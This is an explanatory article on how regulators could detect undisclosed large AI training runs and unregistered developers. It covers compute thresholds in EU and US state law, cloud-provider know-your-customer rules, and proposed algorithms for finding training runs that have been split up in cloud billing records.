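# How regulators detect undisclosed AI training runs and unregistered developers

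## Who has to declare what, and how big a reportable training run is

Detecting undisclosed AI training runs means finding out which developers have trained a large AI model without making the declarations the law requires. This became a practical problem in the mid-2020s, when the European Union and several American states placed special duties on the developers of the largest models. Those laws rely mainly on companies to work out that they have crossed a legal threshold and tell the authority. To find companies that don't report, regulators have to examine electricity demand, satellite images, chip sales, job advertisements, the finished models, the records of firms that rent out computing power, and what employees are willing to disclose.

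None of that evidence means much until the regulator knows what would count as a violation. That takes some law and a little arithmetic.

### Training runs, chips and clusters

An AI model of the kind these laws cover is a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters. A training run is the computation that produces those weights from data. A computer takes text cut into word fragments, called tokens, has the model predict each next token, measures the error, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. A large run repeats this over trillions of tokens. The size of a run is the total number of arithmetic operations it takes, such as additions and multiplications, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). A compute threshold is an amount of training computation above which a legal duty applies.

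Developers train models on AI chips, most of them graphics processors (GPUs) from the American company Nvidia. A cluster is a large group of these chips wired together. Some developers own their clusters, and many rent them from cloud providers such as Amazon, Microsoft or Google, which keep their own records of who used how many chips and for how long.

In ordinary training, the chips must combine their updates after every step, so they need very fast links and usually sit in one building or on one campus. Distributed training lets several sites work independently for many steps before exchanging updates, so one run can spread over smaller clusters with much slower connections between them.

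### The European Union: notice of a model

Of the laws now in force, the EU's AI Act comes closest to requiring developers to declare the run itself. If a general-purpose model took more than 10^25 FLOP to train, the Act presumes that it poses "systemic risk", and its provider must test it, report serious incidents and protect it against theft and tampering. *Article 52* also requires the provider to notify the European Commission without delay, and at most two weeks after the model meets the condition or it becomes known that it will.

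The two-week notification period can start before training does. Companies reserve computing power well in advance, so under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a provider should estimate the total it will use before it begins the large pre-training run, the main run on broad data that later fine-tuning builds on. If the estimate passes 10^25, the provider has two weeks to notify the Commission. If the estimate is lower, the provider has to track its actual use and notify the Commission if the total later passes that threshold. The notice gives the estimate to two significant figures and explains how the provider calculated it.

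These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since 2 August 2026. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025).

The European duty to notify applies to a model and falls on the company that places it on the EU market, wherever that company is based. An American or Chinese developer selling access in Europe is therefore covered. A developer that trains a model with no intention of offering it in the EU appears not to be covered, even if the chips are in Europe, because the Act's definition of a provider depends on placing the model on the market. Narrow models are also out of scope. The Commission's examples include a weather model, a chess player and a transcription system, all trained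 with ten times the computation that normally marks a general-purpose model. Proof that a cluster carried out 10^25 operations therefore does not establish that anyone was required to notify the regulator.

A provider that releases its model as open source has less paperwork but must still notify the Commission. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, a company that modifies somebody else's model becomes a provider itself once the modification takes more than a third of the computation used for the original. Above a lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP, a model that generates language, or turns text into images or video, normally counts as general-purpose. Its provider must keep documentation, publish a summary of the training data and adopt a copyright policy, but does not have to notify the Commission.

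Under Article 52, if the Commission "becomes aware" of a systemic-risk model that the provider has not reported, it may also designate the model as posing systemic risk on its own initiative. A scientific panel can formally alert the Commission to such a model, but the article does not specify how else the Commission might learn of one.

### California, New York and Illinois: duties on a company

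The three American state laws set the line ten times higher, at 10^26 operations. The figure comes from President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, as the law firm McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* points out. All three laws apply only to foundation models, meaning models with broad training data, general output and many possible uses. Under each law, a training run matters chiefly because it changes the company's legal status. Anyone who trains a foundation model over that line, or starts to, becomes a "frontier developer". A frontier developer whose revenue, together with that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year becomes a "large frontier developer" and has much greater obligations.

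California's SB 53 has no register. According to the text in AGORA's archive of AI legislation (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), a large frontier developer must publish a safety framework. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months, a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models internally. Every frontier developer must report critical safety incidents and publish a short transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model. Deploying means making the model available for outsiders to use, so a model that is not released to outsiders requires no transparency report.

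New York also requires large frontier developers to register. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of the law on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Under the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), from 1 January 2027 no large frontier developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model even partly in New York without a current disclosure statement on file. The statement gives the company's identity and trading names, its addresses, its significant owners and three contact people. The company renews it every two years, or sooner if the information changes materially, and the state publishes a list of those who have filed.

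The office that will receive these statements is very new. In September 2026, the local radio station WRFA reported that the office had just made its first full-time hire (*AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines*, 2026).

Illinois Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* counts it as the third such state law. The bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, requires almost the same statement as New York, also from 1 January 2027. Illinois developers must renew theirs every year and send it to the state's emergency management agency. They do not have to publish a framework or undergo an outside audit until 2028.

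Neither statute lists chips, clusters or training runs among the required contents. The two agencies may ask for more, since both laws let them prescribe the form. As the texts stand, though, a company registers once and can then train any number of models under the same entry. A published list makes an absent company easy to spot, at least if it sells its models openly, but does almost nothing to reveal an extra run by a company already on the list.

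Under the revenue test, a start-up can train a frontier model without having to register in New York or Illinois. A run of 10^26 FLOP takes roughly 70 million hours of H100 time (the calculation is below), which costs $140 million at an illustrative price of $2 an hour. A start-up can raise that from investors before it has earned anything. It would still be a frontier developer in all three states, so it would have to report incidents and publish a transparency report on release. Because the test counts affiliates' revenue, a rich parent company can't avoid registration by using a subsidiary that earns nothing.

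Other exclusions are narrower. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state, and it exempts academic research at accredited New York colleges and universities as well as Empire AI, a research computing consortium. California and New York count a developer who "intends to use" more than 10^26 operations as a frontier developer, so the status can apply from the first day of training. The Illinois definition leaves those words out, so a company investigated halfway through a run could argue that it becomes a frontier developer only when the total passes 10^26.

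California may still change its definitions. SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates every year, the first by 1 January 2027, and to consider how well people other than the developer could verify that a company or model is covered. This unusual provision matters for detection because a private company can keep both its revenue and its training computation secret. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, still lists which companies to cover among the choices California has to make.

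### Washington and Beijing

The United States has no standing federal requirement to declare a training run. Executive Order 14110 required developers of models above 10^26 operations to report to the government until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. His June 2026 order called for a "voluntary framework" giving the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, and it expressly disclaims any licensing requirement. A developer that does not take part therefore breaks no federal reporting rule by leaving a training run undeclared.

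China requires declarations for public AI services rather than for training runs. Under the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which the Cyberspace Administration of China and six other agencies issued in 2023, a provider whose public service could shape opinion or mobilise people must pass a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. The Measures set no compute threshold, so even a small chatbot may need a filing. They exclude organisations that develop generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China, however large their training runs.

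### How to compute the size of a run

There are two standard ways to reach the number that all the thresholds depend on, and the European Commission accepts either. One works from the design of the model:

training computation ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 in the formula is roughly the number of operations the computer does per parameter for each training token. Processing the token takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. The Commission applies the formula to a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens and gets 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP, a little under its lower tier. The formula suits "dense" models, which use all their parameters on every token. For a model that uses only some of its parameters at a time, only the active ones are counted.

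The other method works from the hardware:

training computation = chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Peak speed is how fast a chip could run if it never had to wait. Utilisation is the share of that speed the training run actually achieves, since chips spend part of their time waiting for data and for one another. This formula is more useful to an outside regulator, which may be able to learn something about a building full of chips long before anyone discloses how many parameters a model has.

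Completing a training run of 10^26 operations in 100 days would take about 29,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Each H100 has a peak of 989 trillion operations a second in the usual 16-bit arithmetic. At 40% utilisation, a plausible figure for a large run, it does about 396 trillion useful operations a second, or 3.4 × 10^21 in 100 days. An H100 draws up to 700 watts by itself and roughly 1.4 kilowatts with its share of servers, networking and cooling, so the whole cluster would draw about 40 megawatts, roughly the average demand of 33,000 American homes.

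| Threshold | H100s for 100 days at 40% | H100 hours | Power | A dense model of this size, with 17 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 FLOP (EU, general-purpose) | about 29 | 70,000 | 40 kW | 1 billion parameters |
| 10^25 FLOP (EU, systemic risk) | about 2,900 | 7 million | 4 MW | 100 billion parameters |
| 10^26 FLOP (California, New York, Illinois) | about 29,000 | 70 million | 40 MW | 1 trillion parameters |

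The rows describe targets of very different sizes. A site drawing 40 megawatts is a substantial industrial facility. A 4-megawatt cluster would fit in a corner of an ordinary commercial data centre, and 29 chips fit in four standard eight-chip servers. A developer that trains for 200 days instead of a hundred needs only half as many chips. Using newer chips also reduces the number needed. Nvidia's B200 has about 2.3 times the H100's peak 16-bit speed, so each counts as about 2.3 H100-equivalents (the usual unit for adding up unlike chips), and about 13,000 of them would complete the 10^26 run in a hundred days.

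An outside estimate is therefore rough even when the chip count is exact. Suppose an inspector knows that 29,000 H100s trained a model for 100 days but does not know the utilisation. At 30% utilisation the run comes to 7.5 × 10^25 FLOP, which is below the state threshold, and at 50% it comes to 1.25 × 10^26, which is above it. An H100 also runs about twice as fast in 8-bit arithmetic, and the Commission counts every operation equally whatever its precision, so the same chips can reach a threshold in perhaps half the time. Developers' own figures can be imprecise too, because the Commission asks only for an estimate that the provider believes is accurate to within 30%. A provider could in good faith report 8 × 10^24 FLOP for a run that really took 1.04 × 10^25.

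The rules also specify which computation counts. For the 10^25 test, the Commission counts pre-training, fine-tuning and the generation of private synthetic data, including discarded samples. It excludes evaluations, failed experiments and the training of a larger "parent" model from which a smaller one learns. The state laws are much less detailed. They count the original run plus later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and other material modifications. A company can therefore honestly declare far less computation than its chips performed. If an investigator adds up chip-hours and finds more than the company declared, the discrepancy is a reason to ask questions, but it may well have an innocent explanation.

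### Three kinds of evader

Three cases recur throughout the subject, and they call for different evidence.

A visible unregistered developer offers its models openly but has not registered or notified the regulator as the law requires. It may be defiant, or foreign and indifferent to the law, or mistaken about its own compute or revenue. Its existence is public, but the regulator lacks proof that the model passed the compute threshold or that the company passed the revenue test.

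A registered developer with an undisclosed run is a company the regulator already knows that has trained a model without making a required notification or report. Under the AI Act, this could be a 10^25 FLOP model intended for the European market that the company never notified to the Commission. An example is harder to construct under the state laws because the training run alone doesn't trigger a duty. The company violates the law later, for example by releasing the model without a transparency report or withholding a risk assessment of its internal use. The regulator knows which company to watch, but has to pick out the undisclosed run from many legitimate workloads.

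A covert project hides its existence, its hardware or its training from the regulator. It may have no product, website or customers, so the regulator first has to find out that it exists.

A method's detection rate is the share of real violations it flags, and its false-alarm rate is the share of innocent cases it flags. Judging a method requires both, because large undisclosed runs are presumably rare and innocent users of large clusters are common. A regulator might screen 1,000 big cloud customers, five of whom are hiding a reportable run. A method with a 90% detection rate and a 5% false-alarm rate would flag four or five of the guilty customers and about 50 of the innocent ones, so only about one flag in twelve would be real. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.5% would raise that to roughly one in two, even if the detection rate stayed the same.

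## Know-your-customer checks and reports from cloud providers

A cloud provider can estimate from its billing records how much computation a customer has used, without looking at the customer's code or data. It may know far less about who the customer is. A know-your-customer (KYC) duty requires the provider to find out, including who owns or controls the customer. A reporting duty requires it to tell the government when the customer is about to train a very large model. A regulator could then check whether any reported customers are missing from its own list of developers.

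The US Commerce Department drafted such a system in January 2024 but does not appear to have finished it. In November 2026, it brought into force a narrower rule aimed at Chinese companies that rent American chips abroad.

### Where the idea came from

The idea of know-your-customer checks for cloud providers comes from banking. American banks must identify their customers, find out who owns or controls a company, watch for suspicious activity and report it to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a unit of the Treasury. Microsoft called for similar checks on AI computing, and Egan and Heim (2023) then developed the idea into a full proposal for the US government in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*.

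Cloud providers would start their checks as a customer's total computation approached a threshold, set at first around the level used to train GPT-4 or Claude 2, the leading models of the time. The provider would collect the company's registration papers and the names of its directors, board members and beneficial owners (the people who ultimately own or control it), then check them against government registries. It would ask in broad terms what the computing was for, compare the customer with "high-risk" profiles written by the government, and report any match. Possible warning signs include being on a US sanctions list, having money from an unclear source, or requesting much more computing than leading models normally need.

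Cloud providers would report only high-risk customers to the government. This would help in finding foreign militaries, which was one of the proposal's main concerns, but it would be less useful for finding unregistered developers, because an ordinary start-up that never registered would pass every check. To catch that start-up, the government would have to ask for the names of all customers above the threshold.

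### The 2024 proposal, step by step

The U.S. Department of Commerce's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule* (2024) would require something closer to that, though only for foreign customers. Its stated purpose was to stop foreign hackers from misusing American clouds. It would cover any American company that rents out basic computing resources on which customers run their own software.

Before opening an account, the provider has to find out whether the customer and all its beneficial owners are "U.S. persons". A beneficial owner is anyone who exercises substantial control over the customer or owns at least 25% of it. If all of them are U.S. persons, the rule no longer applies to the account. If not, the provider collects names, addresses, the place from which the customer will use the service, the means and source of payment, and contact details. It also logs the IP addresses from which the customer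 manages the account, with dates and times.

The provider would then have to verify the identities, through documents or other means, until it has a "reasonable belief" that it knows who the customer is. Its written procedures, which the draft calls a customer identification programme, would have to state when it will refuse, restrict or close an account if it can't verify the customer. Each provider would certify its programme to Commerce every year, report how many foreign accounts it had failed to verify, and keep its records for two years after an account closed or the customer last used it.

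Providers must separately report any transaction that "could result" in a foreign person training a large AI model with capabilities useful for malicious cyber activity, within 15 days of the transaction or of learning about it. The duty can also arise after a provider has agreed to the work. In one of the draft's examples, an American company agrees to train a modest model for a foreign client, and must report when it later realises that the model will meet the technical conditions.

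The report itself would contain:

- the customer's name, address, payment details and ultimate beneficial owner;
- the estimated number of operations in the training run;
- the expected start and finish dates;
- the type of AI chip;
- the arrangements for protecting the finished weights, and any relevant security breaches in the previous four years.

Cloud providers' reports are very useful to a regulator. For a visible unregistered developer, a report would give a third party's estimate of the computation used, alongside the owner's name. If the customer was a registered developer, the regulator could compare the provider's estimate with the developer's own.

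Getting the report filed is harder. The draft has no FLOP threshold, and Commerce planned to publish the technical conditions separately. The provider's "knowledge" triggers the report. In export law, where the term comes from, knowledge includes being aware that something is highly probable, and deliberately looking away is no defence. Providers would have had to describe the tools they used to detect large training runs, but the draft sets no standard for how well those tools must work. A provider with poor tools and a customer who tells it little could honestly have nothing to report.

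Foreign resellers, which rent computing from an American provider and sell it on, would need their own customer identification programmes. They would report training runs to the American provider, which would have 30 days from the transaction to pass the report to Commerce. If a reseller failed to fix known problems, the provider would have 30 days to end the relationship.

The maximum civil fine was the greater of $250,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction. For a $140 million training run, the maximum would be $280 million. Wilful violations could bring up to 20 years in prison.

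The draft provides no way for Commerce to pass reports to the European Commission or to the state agencies in California, New York and Illinois. Even if the reports were perfect, these regulators would have needed their own arrangements to see them.

### What became of it

The draft rule lost part of its legal basis in January 2025, when President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, the source of the duty to report foreign training runs. The identity checks also rested on a January 2021 order, which the revocation did not affect. AGORA's archive of AI legislation still lists the rule as proposed.

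A bill in Congress also suggests that no general reporting duty exists. In June 2026, Representatives Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar introduced the Cloud Security Act, which would let cloud providers voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, according to the news agency IANS in *US Lawmakers Target China AI Loophole with Cloud Security Act* (2026). There would be little reason to propose this if providers already had to report such misuse.

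Most of the recent activity concerns export controls. The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, but for years a Chinese company could legally rent the same chips in a country such as Malaysia. The Commerce Department decided in 2009, and again in 2014, that renting out computing power is not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

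The Remote Access Security Act would change the underlying law by giving the Commerce Department authority over remote access to controlled chips. The department would decide which customers and chips to restrict. The bill itself does not require customer checks, and the think tank IAPS argues in *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* that the Senate version defines cloud services too narrowly. The House passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to Caixin's *U.S. House Passes Bill to Curb China’s Cloud Access to AI Chips* (2026). Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility* (2026) reports that it was still waiting for a Senate vote at the end of July, and it does not seem to have had one since.

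On 19 November 2026, without waiting for the Senate, the Commerce Department put into force an interim rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which regulates the supply of chips rather than the rental of computing power. Anyone supplying advanced chips now needs a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. Data centres and chip exporters must check their customers, including for any direct or indirect ownership from those countries. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence.

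The threshold for "significant" computing is low by the standards of frontier training. It is 12 million units of total processing performance, an export-control measure that multiplies a chip's peak speed by the bit length of the numbers it processes. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), one data centre or several linked ones can reach the total. An H100 scores about 15,800, so roughly 760 H100s meet the threshold. At 40% utilisation, those chips would need more than a year to complete a 10^25 FLOP run and over ten years for 10^26. A Chinese developer that wants to reach the European 10^25 FLOP threshold in a few months on rented chips would therefore need a data centre well above the "significant" level.

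The United States now has a form of KYC for computing, but it sorts customers by where they are headquartered. The rule does not flag an American, French or Emirati developer that ignores its registration duties. A licence application would also give Commerce information about a data centre and its customers, but not notice that a particular training run is about to begin. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (January 2026), which made checks on remote users a condition for selling certain chips to China, has the same limits.

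### Privacy, cost and foreign rivals

Cloud customers pay partly for secrecy. Some providers sell "confidential computing", which technically prevents the provider from seeing the customer's data, and AI developers have obvious reasons to want it. Egan and Heim reply that KYC needs only facts that the provider already holds for billing, such as the chip-hours, the type of cluster and how the chips are networked. This answers the privacy objection well, but it makes the checks less accurate. Serving a popular model to users also takes huge numbers of chips, and Egan and Heim accept that a provider will struggle to verify what a customer says it is doing. A provider that bills a customer for 70 million H100 hours knows that the customer could have trained a 10^26 FLOP model, but not whether it did.

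They argue that the checks would cost little, because only a few customers at a few very large providers would ever come near the threshold, and a background check is cheap compared with the estimated $50 million it cost to train GPT-4. This argument works for their own scheme but is much weaker for the Commerce draft, which would have required identity checks on every foreign account, including free trials, however little computing the customer used. A provider could apply for an exemption from those checks by showing that it had a good programme against abuse, but it would still have had to report training runs. A regulator interested only in large runs could drop the checks on small accounts and lose almost nothing.

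The third worry is that customers will move to foreign clouds. Egan and Heim opposed a complete ban on Chinese access for this reason, arguing that it would push Chinese developers towards domestic chips and other suppliers, where the US government could not monitor them. An American provider can monitor a customer's usage and cut it off at any time. Egan and Heim hoped that other countries would adopt the same checks, as many have with money laundering. The November 2026 rule is stricter and also covers American chips in foreign data centres, so moving to a Singaporean cloud no longer helps a Chinese customer. Nobody can know yet how many of those customers will turn to Chinese hardware instead.

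### Who falls outside the checks

The largest gap in KYC, which exists even without deception, is that it doesn't cover companies that train on their own chips, because they aren't anyone's customers. Google, Meta and xAI all own very large clusters. Egan and Heim suggested that such companies might keep similar records of their internal use and left the details to further research. But this would be self-reporting, which existing laws already require, and it would lack the independent third party that is KYC's whole advantage.

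Google, Microsoft and Amazon develop models as well as selling computing, so they can act as a check on competitors that rent their chips. But Microsoft has invested billions in its customer OpenAI, as Amazon and Google have in Anthropic. A provider with a stake in its customer has less reason to ask whether the customer has missed a required filing. The Commerce draft recognised that computing can be supplied as an investment. In one of its examples, an American company pays for shares in a foreign developer partly with cloud credits, and must report if it has reason to believe the developer will use them for a large run.

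When an American provider sells computing through a reseller, the provider sees one large account, while the reseller knows who the users are. Under the draft, the quality of the information about those users would have depended on the reseller, a foreign company with a commercial interest in keeping its clients, and on how hard the American provider pressed it. Egan and Heim wanted providers to investigate anyone to whom a customer sublets computing.

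Shell companies can hide their owners, which is a problem for any identity check. The Commerce draft made the problem worse by exempting wholly American customers. Providers would have had to use reasonable diligence when a customer claimed to be American, but a covert project that passed as American would have escaped both the record-keeping and the reporting duty. Real American developers, the most likely subjects of the California, New York and Illinois laws, would also have been exempt from both.

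The draft also applied only to American providers and only to computing located in the United States, so a Chinese developer using a Chinese cloud would not have been checked or reported.

### What banks' experience suggests

Banks have checked customers and reported suspicious activity for decades, with discouraging results. FinCEN received about 4.6 million suspicious-activity reports in fiscal year 2023. The Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for large American banks, surveyed 19 institutions about their work in 2017. They had reviewed about 16 million automated alerts and filed some 640,000 suspicious-activity reports. At the median bank that kept track, about 4% of the reports led to a follow-up inquiry from law enforcement. If that rate held for all 19, roughly one alert in 600 produced an inquiry. The banks had an interest in making the system look wasteful, and investigators also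 search FinCEN's database without contacting the bank, so the true share of reports that prove useful is higher, though nobody seems to have a firm figure for it.

The checks are expensive, too. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that American financial institutions spent $40.7 billion on financial-crime compliance in 2022. The estimate comes from LexisNexis Risk Solutions, which sells compliance products. FinCEN's 2024 budget, by comparison, was $229 million.

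The flood of useless reports that banks file would mostly not carry over to computing, because there would be far fewer reports. Banks handle millions of customers and report cash transactions above $10,000. Very few organisations can spend $140 million on a training run, so with a threshold that high, one official could quickly read a report on each of them.

The evidence on shell companies is more troubling for a cloud regulator. In an experiment described in *Global Shell Games* (2014), Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman posed as consultants and emailed more than 3,700 firms in 182 countries that set up companies for clients. Of the replies, 48% included no request for proper identification and 22% included no request for any identity documents. These figures show how easily someone can obtain an anonymous company, but not how often that company would pass a bank's or a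 cloud provider's checks. A customer spending hundreds of millions of dollars would presumably get more scrutiny than an email from a stranger, but the provider would be checking company documents that came from firms like these.

Governments know about the weakness but have had trouble fixing it. When Egan and Heim were writing, FinCEN was about to require companies registered in the United States to name the people who control them. The requirement took effect in January 2024, but in March 2025 FinCEN exempted all companies formed in the country.

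Egan and Heim note that American regulators did not enforce bank reporting rules from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied. Reporting rose sharply after the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty. Customers responded by splitting up their transactions to stay under the reporting threshold, a tactic known as structuring. Anyone who can divide a training run among several accounts or providers could do the same.

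## Finding split or unreported training runs in cloud records

A customer that splits a training run among several accounts still has to pay for every chip-hour, so each provider has a record of its own piece, though that piece may not look unusual. To find the run, investigators have to work out which jobs, or workloads (single computing tasks with the hardware reserved for them), could be training, then add up those that may belong together.

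Two papers describe how cloud providers could find split or unreported training runs without reading a customer's code or data. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) surveys what providers already record. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) presents two algorithms that use those records.

### What providers already record

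Heim and colleagues interviewed six commercial providers, large and small, between October 2023 and February 2024, and read providers' privacy policies. They found that providers already collect most of the useful data, for billing, maintenance and fraud prevention.

| Record | What it reveals about a job | Who collects it |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and network booked | Tens of thousands of chips on fast links suggest large-scale training | All providers, to set up the hardware |
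| Hours of use | Together with the type of chip, a ceiling on the total computation | All providers, for billing |
| Traffic between servers | Which machines are working together, and sometimes on what kind of job | Some providers, for maintenance |
| Traffic in and out of the cluster | Whether machines elsewhere took part | Providers meter it and sometimes bill for it |
| Power draw | How hard the chips are working | Some providers |
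| Chip and memory utilisation | Usually steady in training, variable when a model is answering users | Some providers, though it is difficult when the customer controls the whole machine |

A customer can hardly falsify the first two records, because the provider allocates the hardware itself. The customer could distort the power, traffic and utilisation readings, but Heim and colleagues expect that to waste a lot of expensive computing, although they did not measure how much.

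Providers design their systems so that they normally cannot inspect the code, training data or model weights. This makes split runs hard to identify, because the provider can't see whether a customer's second job continued training the model from the first or started a new one.

Heim and colleagues call the next step compute accounting. In the simplest version, the provider estimates a customer's total compute from the chips and hours on the bill and an assumed utilisation rate. Assuming full utilisation gives an upper limit. Even at its full 8-bit speed, an H100 needs about 14 million hours to perform 10^26 operations, so a customer that has bought fewer hours cannot have completed a run of that size on that provider's H100s. Billing records are therefore more useful for ruling customers out than for proving that a run took place.

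### Sorting the jobs

The first of Seferis and Fist's algorithms sorts each job into one of three classes.

1. The provider identifies the customer and asks what the job is for. If the customer says it is training, the algorithm classes it as training.
2. Otherwise the provider works out three figures: the job's total computation, its speed in operations per second, and the bandwidth between its servers, meaning how much data they can exchange per second.
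3. The algorithm compares each figure with a threshold. A job that reaches all three is "training", a job that reaches one or two is "potentially training", and a job that reaches none is "non-training".

For a legal threshold of 10^26 operations, Seferis and Fist suggest setting the first threshold at 10^24, about what 290 H100s can perform in 100 days. It has to be that low because a job may be one piece of a larger training run. To stay below it, a customer would have to split a 10^26 run into more than a hundred pieces, and each piece would also have to stay below the other two thresholds.

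They give a rule for setting the speed threshold but no figure. A customer that stays below the threshold should need at least three or four years to train a frontier model. For a run of 10^26 operations, the threshold would be around 10^18 operations per second, or between 2,000 and 2,700 H100s at 40% utilisation. The bandwidth threshold should match the fastest links between chips.

Seferis and Fist argue that disguise doesn't help against this test, because a training job padded with fake activity still needs the same computation, speed and bandwidth. The argument is sound within limits, since the provider can take the computation and speed figures from the booking. But disguise fails because the algorithm flags almost every big job as suspicious, including those that serve a popular chatbot or simulate the weather.

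*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) objects that the defence fails if customers can disguise training as other work. That seems too strong for the first pass, because a disguised job is still large enough to be flagged. The objection applies fully at the next stage, when an inspector has to decide which flagged jobs were training.

### Adding the pieces together

The second algorithm looks at one customer at a time.

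1. It collects the customer's jobs and drops those classed as non-training.
2. For every period between the start of the first job and the end of the last, it adds up the jobs that ran one after another. If the total reaches the legal threshold, or the average speed reaches the speed threshold, it flags the customer for inspection.
3. It finds jobs that ran at the same time and exchanged more than a set amount of data. It adds up their computation and applies the same two tests.
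4. It combines the successive and simultaneous jobs and tests them again.

Suppose a developer rents 29,000 H100s for 30 days, five times in a row. At 40% utilisation, each job comes to about 3 × 10^25 FLOP. A provider that reports only single jobs above 10^26 would report nothing. The first algorithm would class all five as at least potentially training, because each is 30 times the 10^24 threshold. The second would add them up, and the total would reach 1.2 × 10^26 with the fourth job, passing 10^26, and 1.5 × 10^26 with the fifth.

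The algorithm can flag the developer before the first job starts if all five are booked in advance. If the developer books them one at a time, the provider must keep finished jobs in the calculation. The published algorithm takes only running or booked jobs as input, so it would need a small correction.

In this example, though, the algorithm would flag the first job immediately, rather than the fourth, because the developer's cluster runs at about 1.1 × 10^19 operations per second, more than ten times the speed threshold. That threshold is 10^26 operations divided by three years, so any customer that reaches 10^26 operations in less than three years must have averaged a higher speed. Adding up the jobs makes a difference only for slower customers.

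This makes the algorithm very sensitive, probably too sensitive to use as published. An hour on 3,000 H100s would trigger a flag, although it uses less than one twenty-thousandth of the computation in a 10^26 run. A regulator would do better to start adding up the computation when it detects high speed, and to send inspectors only when the total approaches the legal threshold.

Even a correct total does not prove a violation. The developer in the example may have trained one model in five stages, using 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP and exceeding the American state threshold, or five separate models of 3 × 10^25 FLOP each, all below it. The provider's records look the same in both cases. The distinction matters little under the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, which each job exceeds by itself. Heim and colleagues suggest that the customer could explain its jobs to the provider, which would check the explanation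 against actual usage. In future, security features built into the chips may let a customer prove facts about a job without revealing its code or data, but providers do not yet routinely use them for this.

### Pieces that run at the same time

Successive jobs in a split training run need to exchange little data. A partly trained model with a trillion parameters takes up perhaps two to twenty terabytes, depending on what the developer saves with it, and has to move only once between stages. The second algorithm therefore adds up the computing used by successive jobs whether or not data passed between them.

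If two clusters are training one model at the same time, they have to keep exchanging updates, and the algorithm uses this traffic to connect them. In ordinary training, if a trillion-parameter model takes a million steps and the clusters exchange two bytes per parameter after each one, each cluster sends about two million terabytes.

Distributed training needs much less traffic. Seferis and Fist cite experiments that cut it about 500-fold, which in this example would leave 4,000 terabytes, or an average of 3.7 gigabits per second over 100 days. They argue that this traffic would still stand out because a normal training job exchanges almost nothing with the outside world, and the split run's exchanges would come at regular intervals. They note that the experiments used only 32 chips and models of at most a billion parameters.

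Their first argument is convincing for a customer that only trains models. It is weaker for one that also serves users or moves large video collections between sites, since thousands of terabytes may be normal for that customer. The regular timing is also an unreliable clue. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) reports that the machines training a model called INTELLECT-1 over the internet synchronised only once every 38 minutes, and says a developer could probably mask the pattern.

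Seferis and Fist acknowledge that their method would fail if developers learned to train the parts of a frontier model almost independently and combine them at the end, because there would be next to no traffic to detect.

### Is detection "likely feasible"?

Seferis and Fist list the ways of splitting or disguising a run and argue that, if their assumptions hold, the algorithms would catch each one except the low-traffic case. They did not test the algorithms on real or simulated cloud records, so the method's detection and false-alarm rates have not been measured.

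The method assumes that fewer than ten cloud providers can run frontier training. Seferis and Fist say the exact number isn't important, but the method needs every relevant provider to take part. A developer splitting a run can also use providers that couldn't handle the whole run. One piece of 3 × 10^25 FLOP takes 100 days on about 8,800 H100s or about 3,800 of the newer B200s.

Cloud providers other than the well-known American ones can already supply enough compute for a 10^26 FLOP training run. *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026) describes a $1.2 billion deal that gives the Chinese company Tencent access to 15,000 B200s at a Japanese cloud provider. At 40% utilisation, those chips could complete such a run in about 85 days. Data centres with such customers now need an American licence for new chips, but this requirement doesn't put their records into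 a shared system.

Heim and colleagues offer another reason to think splitting is impractical. Each new generation of models tends to need about ten times as much computation as the last. If lawmakers set the threshold just above today's largest models, a developer of the next generation would have to find more than ten providers to keep every piece below it. This is a good argument about a run of 10^27 FLOP under a 10^26 threshold, but a run of 1.5 × 10^26 needs only two providers, and a developer trying to avoid detection could choose to train a model of that size.

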